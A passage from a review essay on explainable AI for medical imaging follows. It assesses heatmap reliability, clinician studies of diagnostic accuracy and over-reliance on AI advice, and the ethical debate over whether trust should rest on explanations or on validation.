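The most general finding is that an accurate network may still produce badly placed heatmaps, so measuring accuracy cannot replace testing the explanation. Researchers have seen this with several network designs and with X-rays, CT, MRI and retinal photographs. In the brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, for example, the networks classified scans accurately, but their Grad-CAM maps matched the outlined tumours poorly.

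The ranking of methods is much less stable. XRAI located disease better than Grad-CAM in Arun's study but failed the weight test that Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation passed that test on chest X-rays but had failed it on ordinary photographs in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM made no significant difference on the retinal photographs.

The quality of an explanation also depends on the network, and many comparisons change the network and the explanation method together. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 marked the right slice of the scan, and none accurately marked the centre of the lesion. Attention maps from the paper's own transformer did better, but attention maps did badly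 in the audit of vision-language models. Attention maps evidently vary too much to be trusted or rejected as a group.

In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) applied Grad-CAM to four convolutional networks and a transformer trained on 1,190 lung CT slices from 110 patients. Panboonyuen defines scores for location, faithfulness and consistency but reports no values for them, and bases the conclusions about heatmaps on looking at ten images. The abstract contains the claim that Grad-CAM is markedly less faithful for the transformer, while the body of the paper contains the claim that the transformer has the most precise maps. Both claims could be true, since a well-placed map can be unfaithful, but the paper has no measurements to support either.

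## Studies with clinicians: what explanations do to diagnosis and reliance

Researchers test whether explanations improve diagnosis by having clinicians assess cases with and without them. The most informative comparison is between showing clinicians the AI's diagnosis alone and showing it with an explanation. A comparison with unaided clinicians cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the diagnosis. Explanations often raise clinicians' trust or confidence, but in studies that isolate their effect, gains in accuracy are usually small or absent. There is also little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong.

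### Fifty-one studies, most of them small

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The median study had ten clinicians. Heatmaps or other methods that score parts of the input were tested in 37 studies, explanations based on examples in eleven, and explanations based on clinical concepts in six.

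The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk. These ratings and the counts of study designs each add up to 52, one more than the number of studies, so the reviewers probably put one study in two categories. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however careful its design.

For studies that measured an outcome directly, the review reports these results:

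| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety (accepting wrong advice) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are less encouraging than they look. The reviewers cite, for example, an experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas from 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without help, rose to 87.7 per cent when they then saw the AI's prediction, and reached 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Most of the gain came with the prediction, and the further 0.8 points with the heatmap were not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed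 because of the explanation, 31 per cent were changes for the worse.

Ud Din and colleagues report all of this but still cite the full rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as a positive effect. Their count of positive studies therefore includes at least one in which the AI helped but the explanation added almost nothing.

In the largest study in the review, Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people with no medical expertise to see counterfactual images or heatmaps from one of two methods. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, and the reviewers treat this as their strongest evidence for explanations based on examples. The review also includes these participants in its total of 861 clinicians, although the paper's title makes clear that they were not medical experts.

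Many of the positive results for understanding and trust come from asking clinicians what they thought. In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers collected only opinions or a visual check by a few specialists. Such ratings can be too favorable. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they believed.

### How researchers measure reliance

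To measure reliance, researchers compare each decision with both the AI's advice and the correct answer, which shows when people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, found that many researchers also report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but these rates don't show whether people were right to do so.

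Even a low rate of over-reliance can mislead. A radiologist who rejects wrong advice may have seen through it, or may simply have disagreed with the AI on that case from the start. For this reason, most of the 22 experiments used two steps. Participants recorded their own answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. Researchers can then calculate two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

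$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct first answers kept}}{\text{cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 films. On 20 of them her first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer on 12, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. On another 10 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 7, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. The advice has corrected 12 errors and caused 3. A good explanation would raise both rates, while one that raises the first and lowers the second only makes her more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it is right.

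More compliance can still improve accuracy if the model is usually right. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the change in accuracy that an explanation brings is

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = p\,\Delta_R - (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

where p is the share of cases on which the model is right, Δ<sub>R</sub> is the rise in acceptance of right advice and Δ<sub>W</sub> is the rise in acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose an explanation raises the first by 2 percentage points and the second by 6. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rises by 1.2 points. With one that is right 60 per cent of the time, it falls by 1.2 points. An experiment can therefore show a gain in accuracy even though the explanation has made automation bias worse.

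Experiments that use the two-step procedure may underestimate how much clinicians rely on software that shows its answer immediately. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's makes people think for themselves, and some researchers use this step on purpose to reduce over-reliance.

### Two experiments on melanoma

The clearest example of explanations raising trust without improving diagnosis comes from dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. It predicts features that dermatologists look for, such as thick branched lines or grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names the features and outlines them on the photograph. The team chose outlines because the dermatologists it consulted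 complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion.

Clinicians diagnosed photographs in three phases: without AI, with the system's diagnosis, and with both the diagnosis and its explanation. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| Measure | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
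| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis significantly improved accuracy, but adding an explanation brought no significant further gain among the 116 clinicians. The explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system's diagnoses by about 18 per cent. They also agreed with the system slightly more often when it explained its diagnosis.

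The increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have made over-reliance considerably worse.

The extra trust also had little to do with the system's certainty. In the third phase the software displayed its certainty, yet clinicians' average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not. When both the clinician and the system diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if they had picked out the same features (a correlation of 0.23), so clinicians were to some extent rewarding plausibility.

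Much the same team found a gain in accuracy the following year. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 photographs twice, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

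The average gain of 2.8 points is small. Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight moles, so changing one answer moves balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, and the gain amounts to less than half an extra correct answer per person. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant in so small a group.

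The order of the phases is a bigger problem, because the explanations always came second. The team acknowledges that the first reading may have influenced the second, but argues from radiology research that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. Doctors who forget the images would still benefit from practice with the task and the software. Without a group that saw the plain diagnosis twice, nobody can tell how much of the 2.8 points came from the explanations.

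If the gain is real, simpler explanations may have contributed to it, as the 2025 paper suggests. The 2024 system showed every feature it predicted, including doubtful ones, while the 2025 version showed only the one predicted with the highest confidence. The paper also notes that the newer system was more accurate and that the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence as they worked.

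Another experiment counts against detailed explanations. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the added detail made the output harder to understand, left trust unchanged and reduced diagnostic accuracy.

The eye-tracking data suggest that explanations did not make the dermatologists' work easier. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes paused on the screen an average of 14.2 times per case without explanations and 16.7 times with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. The dermatologists could have paused more because they were checking carefully or because they had more to read.

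### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

The largest recent gain comes from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short patient description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

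The team randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three each saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in a different format. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third format, which the team calls chain-of-thought, gave step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

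| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first item on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

The 12.2-point gain is relative to using no AI. Compared with the standard output, step-by-step reasoning brought a gain of 7.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is the better estimate of what the reasoning added, but part of it may come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. If every radiologist had missed that extra case with the standard output and solved it with the step-by-step version, it would account for 5 of the 7.2 points.

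Spitzer and colleagues examined this problem in two ways and got different results. They first used a regression to adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the other two AI groups. They then kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, and found no significant effect of the step-by-step format. Accuracy on these cases was 89.6 per cent with the standard output, 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8 per cent with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists without AI scored 77.6 per cent.

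The team makes a fair objection that matching removes the cases on which the format could matter most, and the smaller set also makes a real effect harder to detect. But the matched cases are the only ones on which all three groups received equally good advice, and on those the step-by-step format was not the best. The regression compares formats that failed on different cases, and with only 20 cases, one or two unusual ones could affect the result.

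Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helps because radiologists can check it and catch errors. If so, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning should have rejected more of its wrong diagnoses. The table shows how often each group gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
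| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted 30.4 per cent of wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw the standard output, a bare answer, so the reasoning did not help them catch more errors. It looks protective only when compared with the differential diagnosis, which led radiologists to accept most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. The team suggests that a list of five possibilities seems complete and discourages doctors from considering others.

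The quality of the reasoning also mattered little. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it 90.8 per cent of the time if the explanation was right and 94.0 per cent if it was wrong. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, a wrong explanation should have made them more hesitant. They may have judged the diagnosis from the images and the patient's description, and read the explanation as support for a diagnosis they already found convincing.

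The format may still have helped in other ways, such as by drawing attention to a finding that a radiologist had overlooked. But GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so on these cases radiologists could have gained much of the possible benefit by accepting its answers more often, whatever reasons it gave.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Explanations are supposed to let a doctor recognise a bad diagnosis by its bad reasons. Few researchers have tested this directly. The six studies in the review that did so had 86 participants between them:

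| Study | Participants | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues (2024) | 16 | Similar past cases instead of a heatmap | Positive: accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Cabitza and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Evidence for and against a diagnosis | Positive: accuracy rose and trust was better placed |
| Gallée and colleagues (2024) | 6 | Clinical attributes and prototypes | Mixed: confidence rose for right and wrong predictions |
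| Natali and colleagues (2023) | 16 | Coloured saliency maps | No effect |
| Bergomi and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Several formats, including SHAP | Negative: 86% compliance, even on cases the AI had misclassified |
| Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) | 28 | Increasingly detailed explanations | Negative: accuracy fell |

The two positive results came from one research group, which had designed its explanations to make doctors stop and compare. The negative result from Rezaeian and colleagues is a fall in accuracy, which does not necessarily mean that clinicians accepted more wrong advice. The count of two positive and two negative studies is therefore weak evidence about explanations in general.

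Larger experiments are more discouraging. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states. Advice from a biased model harmed their diagnoses, and explanations did not significantly offset the harm. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues describe this experiment but excluded it from the 51 in their review because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. It therefore shows how radiologists respond to explanations of this kind, but not how well any real method works.

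Doctors may also fail to look at explanations when they most need them. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking and found that physicians paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. An explanation can prompt closer scrutiny of bad advice only if it differs visibly from an explanation of good advice, and the heatmap tests give little reason to expect that it will.

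Clinicians' preferences are not a reliable guide to safety either. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 participants, 15 per cent of them medical students, chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation. Participants rated a box around the disease combined with a written report as the best format, and 88 per cent agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of the AI's diagnoses were wrong, and participants trusted half of the wrong ones. Even with the format they rated best, 32 per cent of participants' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20 per cent were partly wrong.

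Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses in this survey, and participants found them harder to understand than no explanation at all. But each participant saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis per format, so an unusually hard X-ray could have made a format look more harmful than it is. The ranking of formats is therefore much less certain than the finding that people accepted many wrong diagnoses.

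### Who decides that the AI was wrong

Every measure of reliance depends on a reference standard, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct. If that standard is wrong about an image, a reader who sensibly follows the AI may count as over-reliant, and one who accepts the AI's mistake may count as relying on it appropriately. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) measured how much this can matter by scoring the same decisions against two standards.

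Their participants were 51 high-school students, so the results don't show how doctors behave. The students looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, at least 28 days apart. About half started with the AI. In the AI session, they gave a first answer, saw the network's prediction with its confidence and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the images so that the network's predictions matched the public dataset's labels on 35 of the 50.

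A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing those labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in an uncertain grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, they disagreed with the original label five times, each time seeing disease in a knee that the dataset listed as healthy.

| Measure | Original labels, 50 images | New standard, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
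| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The AI improved accuracy significantly under the original labels, but the gain was smaller under the new standard and not significant in the main analysis. Measured over-reliance fell by half, from 15.6 to 7.8 per cent. Dropping the 23 uncertain images reduced it to 11.4 per cent, and correcting the labels on the remaining 27 accounted for the rest.

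The second change reclassified decisions in both directions. The network had predicted disease in three of the five relabelled knees, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. It had predicted that the other two were healthy, so 51 decisions to agree with it became over-reliance.

The new standard may not be closer to the truth. The three readers agreed on exact grades only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.181, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and on average they graded disease as more severe than the original readers had. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that the results were unstable, without claiming that either set of labels was right.

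The published over-reliance rate of 15.6 per cent is a share of all decisions, including those on which the AI was right. As a share of the decisions on which the AI was wrong, over-reliance was 52 per cent by the original labels and 35 per cent by the new standard. Only these larger figures are comparable with the 63 to 68 per cent in the first melanoma experiment. Comparing the 15.6 per cent with the dermatologists' figures would wrongly suggest that teenagers resist bad advice far better than doctors do.

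The correct diagnosis can be established more firmly for some tasks than for others. The melanoma photographs came from lesions that pathologists had examined after a biopsy, so their labels depend less on a panel's opinion. Early arthritis on an X-ray has no such confirming test, and labels drawn from radiologists' written reports, as in ChestX-ray14, also lack independent confirmation.

### Explanations in working hospitals

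Evidence from routine care is scarce, and the best-known example has been misreported. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) reports on a deep-learning tool introduced in two California emergency departments during the first wave of the pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues describe the study as one in which 45 physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

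The original paper supports neither part of that description. The team surveyed 45 physicians about 202 X-rays but never compared their diagnoses with and without the tool. In 41 of the 202 responses (20 per cent), physicians said the tool had contributed to their decisions. Six of these responses mentioned the final diagnosis, 12 the treatment plan and 11 the choice of further tests. Several physicians said the tool had led them to order COVID-19 tests that came back positive, for patients whose infection they might otherwise have missed.

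The coloured overlay displayed the network's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at each point on the X-ray, so it was not a Grad-CAM map either. Because the overlay was the prediction itself, the study cannot show what an explanation adds to a prediction. It does suggest that AI output affects a minority of decisions in a busy emergency department, though physicians could decline the survey and those who answered may not be typical.

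More recently, Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of ultrasound scans used to check a baby's growth before birth, with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The system explained its assessment through anatomical landmarks and image quality, and the clinicians found its outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4 per cent of cases. These ratings are good evidence that clinicians in several hospitals can work with such explanations, but they do not establish that the explanations improved anyone's assessment.

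Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries in a three-centre study that used ultrasound videos and an AI with real-time explanations. Ud Din and colleagues contrast this success with the emergency-department study, but they do not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's grading.

### When an explanation is likely to help

The type of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. In two studies of prostate MRI, each with ten radiologists, Gulum and colleagues found that heatmaps and similar methods did not improve lesion detection, and the radiologists complained that the maps marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists explanations based on clinical concepts for the same kind of scan, and reported better understanding, trust and scoring. The networks and study designs also differed, so this comparison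 is suggestive at best.

Ud Din and colleagues favour examples and concepts over heatmaps because they make doctors compare alternatives. Evidence from outside medicine supports encouraging comparison more than it supports using examples. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists both example-based and feature-highlighting explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Methods that made people think before accepting an answer, or gave them a second opinion, did better. Nearly all of these experiments used lay people, but they suggest that the benefits in the two positive studies by Cabitza and colleagues may have come more from the effort required of doctors than from the examples.

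An explanation therefore seems most likely to improve a diagnosis when it is brief and names something the doctor can check on the image. A dermatologist told that a mole has grey patterns can look for them, and has reason to doubt the diagnosis if they are absent. This works only if the system's answer depends on the feature it names. When doctors cannot check an explanation, or do not try, it is more likely to raise their confidence in the answer whether it is right or wrong.

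A typical study is too small to tell these cases apart. The first melanoma experiment, with 116 clinicians, could estimate the change in acceptance of wrong advice only to within about 6 points. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a similar study with ten clinicians, the median in the review, would have a margin of about 20 points. Such a study could miss a large increase in automation bias, and any large benefit it found could easily be due to chance.

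Vignettes, which are short written or pictured cases that doctors judge outside normal work, have some limits that more participants would not fix. Half of the lesions in the 2025 melanoma study were melanomas, whereas most moles in a clinic are harmless. A doctor who expects frequent disease and frequent AI errors may check explanations more carefully than one who has seen the software be right all week. Doctors judging a vignette also cannot question the patient and have no other patients waiting. None of the 51 studies in the review followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn when to distrust a system or simply stop reading its explanations, and none measured whether patients fared better.

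## Should trust in a black-box diagnosis rest on explanations?

Experiments with clinicians give little reason to require explanations as a way to improve accuracy. The case for requiring them depends more on what doctors owe their patients and on how anyone can know that a diagnosis is sound. Some ethicists argue that a doctor needs to know why the model produced its diagnosis. Others would trust a black box that has done well in thorough tests, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions. Much of their disagreement is about whether a heatmap or a list of features shows how the model reached its diagnosis.

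### Reasons a doctor can check and pass on

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) point out that even a thoroughly validated model makes mistakes, so doctors will sometimes disagree with it. A doctor who sees only a score can defer to the model or ignore it, but has no way to settle the disagreement. Seeing which factors produced the score lets the doctor judge whether they make clinical sense, answer for the decision later, and tell the patient the reasons. Amann and colleagues conclude that explainability is an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical decisions.

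This argument works only if the explanation shows the factors the model used. Amann and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, though they think some are still valuable. They also accept that explanations help mostly with systematic errors, such as those from unrepresentative training data, and much less with random ones. In their legal discussion, they accept that performance alone can be enough where no explanation is possible. If current methods cannot explain an individual image diagnosis, a hospital could therefore use a well-validated black box without breaking their rule.

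A doctor can also misjudge a good model by its explanation. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, showed this with simulated hospital patients. They chose what would cause kidney disease, generated 20,000 patients on that basis, and trained a model to diagnose the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. On 100,000 new simulated patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and its predicted probabilities closely matched the actual rates of disease. They then used SHAP to explain the model and compared the explanation with the causes they had chosen.

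In the simulation, age raised the risk of kidney disease, yet SHAP showed that the model gave older patients lower scores. The data included only people in hospital, and older people are often there for other reasons, so a younger inpatient was more likely to have kidney disease than an older one. The pattern was real in hospitals, but a doctor who knew that the disease becomes more common with age might have concluded that the model was faulty. Insulin did not cause kidney disease, but it had the most influence on the scores because it identified patients with diabetes, which the model had no direct record of. Smoking, a real cause, had the least influence because blood pressure already supplied most of the same information.

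Carriero and colleagues conclude that these methods describe patterns in the training data and reveal little about what causes disease. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research hub CHAI, responds to this kind of concern by arguing that healthcare staff are used to subtle distinctions and can judge an explanation's usefulness once they know the danger. But a doctor who knows the general danger still can't tell from that alone whether a particular odd-looking feature is a harmless hospital pattern or a fault.

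Checking also takes time. In a *Lancet* viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI often shrinks to cursory approval (summarised on the online health forum HIFA in *Who's really in the loop?*, 2026). Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler think that for urgent decisions a well-designed black box may be ethically better than a poor explainable system (*Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, 2024). Two of the 2020 team have since softened their position, accepting with other colleagues that explainability is not always necessary and can mislead (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, *To explain or not to explain?*, 2022).

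### A track record instead of reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify decisions about individual patients. They would base trust on rigorous validation with new patients from both the original source and elsewhere. Oakden-Rayner, who led the team that exposed the chest-drain shortcut, takes this position knowing that networks can rely on such shortcuts. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that researchers should study how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together.

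Durán and Jongsma (2021) give this view a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Suppose an algorithm P produces an explanation of a black box A. Anyone who believes the explanation needs a reason to think that it describes A correctly. If the only reason is that P's heatmap looks convincing, the problem of justifying trust has moved from A to P.

Durán and Jongsma prefer computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability can come from comparing the algorithm's output with known answers, checking that its results are not artefacts of its assumptions, reviewing its past successes and failures, and asking experts. The paper is inconsistent about whether computational reliabilism requires transparency. The abstract says it does not, while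 a later passage calls transparency necessary but not sufficient.

Durán and Jongsma's argument about P and A doesn't rule out explanations in general. If a track record can justify belief in a diagnosis that nobody can follow, it can also justify belief in a heatmap. By their standard, an explanation method would deserve some trust if it had repeatedly picked out the features that networks were known to use on the same kind of image. Few explanation methods in medicine have such a record.

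Doctors must still decide how to act on a reliable result. In one of Durán and Jongsma's examples, an algorithm detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first, and an explanation of the algorithm would not settle their disagreement.

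Defenders of black boxes often compare them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that medicine treats some tools differently. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because they need to understand how it can fail. The comparison is also imperfect because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas the images a network receives vary with the scanner and how staff use it. This variation is a good reason to repeat the validation at each hospital, but it doesn't make a heatmap more reliable.

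Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between explanation and validation a "false dichotomy", since a hospital can demand both. Their point is strongest where validation on past data would miss a fault. Suppose a hospital tests the pneumothorax network on 1,000 films of collapsed lungs, 800 with a chest drain and 200 without. If the network detects 95 per cent of the cases with a drain and 50 per cent of those without, it detects 86 per cent overall but misses half of the untreated patients. Films from a second hospital with a similar mix would give a similar overall figure. Separate results for the two groups would reveal the problem, but only if someone had recorded which films showed a drain.

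Testing a model on more past data can confirm a dangerous pattern. Caruana and colleagues (2015) discussed a neural network that predicted who would die of pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. The network should be tested for that particular use, but someone first has to notice that it differs from predicting deaths under usual care. This is much easier when the model openly shows that it lowers the risk for asthma.

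In other cases, validation revealed faults that doctors could not find. Amann and colleagues cite an X-ray model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that had learned to recognise the machine used for high-risk patients. They say explanations could have caught this fault early, but testing also exposed it, because the model's performance fell sharply as soon as researchers tried it elsewhere. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw these alerts one patient at a time, so an explanation of each alert would not have given them either figure.

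The validation that Ghassemi and colleagues call for is often missing, and the sepsis model is one example. Only two of the 61 dental teams tested their models on outside data. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 studies, reports that many of the high accuracy figures came from internal tests. That review is weak evidence because its published text still contains a note telling its authors to check their search counts.

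### Models that show their own steps

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, rejects post-hoc explanation for such decisions and recommends interpretable models. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because an explanation that did could replace the model. If an interpretable model is equally accurate, a hospital gains nothing from the black box that would justify the risk of a wrong explanation. Rudin thinks equal accuracy is achievable more often than people assume, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability often comes from poor modelling.

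It is much less clear whether this holds for medical images. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods, and an accurate set of simple rules for predicting whether offenders will be arrested again. Both use recorded facts about people, such as age, that are meaningful on their own. An image model first has to turn pixels, which mean nothing individually, into findings. Concept bottleneck and prototype models usually use a deep network for that step.

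In an invented example, a concept bottleneck model scores each film for a visible lung edge and reports pneumothorax if the score is above 0.5. A faint edge adds 0.4 to the score, but the network has also learned to add 0.3 when it detects a chest drain. A film with a faint edge and a drain scores 0.7, so the model reports a visible lung edge and a pneumothorax. The same edge without a drain scores 0.4, and the model reports neither. A doctor can follow every step from finding to diagnosis without discovering that the drain made the difference. Erasing the drain from the image and scoring the image again would reveal its effect.

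Prototype models carry a similar risk. A doctor who sees two matching patches side by side may assume that the network matched the lung edge when it matched the brightness or the tube. A readable design also does not guarantee better decisions. In the melanoma experiments, naming a mole's features added little or nothing to doctors' accuracy.

Carriero and colleagues extend their warning to fully transparent models. A simple regression trained on their simulated inpatients could also show risk falling with age, and anyone could read the coefficient and still draw the wrong conclusion about why risk falls.

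Rudin's advice is therefore sound when developers have compared a readable model with a black box on the same patients and found no real loss of accuracy. If the black box detects 90 of 100 cancers and the readable model detects 87, someone has to show that readability has benefits that make up for missing three more cancers. Doctors might catch more of the readable model's mistakes and do better with it overall, but only a study with doctors could show this.

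### What an untested explanation adds

For a doctor deciding whether to believe a diagnosis, an explanation is evidence only if it tends to look different when the model is right and when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact. If E means that the heatmap looks sensible, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{right})}{P(E\mid \text{wrong})}$$

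Suppose 80 per cent of the network's pneumothorax diagnoses are right. If sensible maps accompany 70 per cent of right diagnoses and 35 per cent of wrong ones, a diagnosis with a sensible map has an 89 per cent chance of being right. If they accompany 70 per cent of both, the chance stays at 80 per cent. Until someone measures these two rates, a sensible map gives a doctor no basis for more confidence, although the melanoma experiments suggest that many doctors would become more confident anyway.

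Untested explanations affect all three positions. A doctor who needs reasons may check factors the model never used and repeat them to the patient. For those who rely on validation, the network's accuracy no longer predicts how well doctors will do with it, because an untested heatmap may change which diagnoses they accept. Developers who call a model interpretable may feel they don't need to test whether its stated findings are genuine.

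In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues warn against requiring post-hoc explanations. In a passage quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better.

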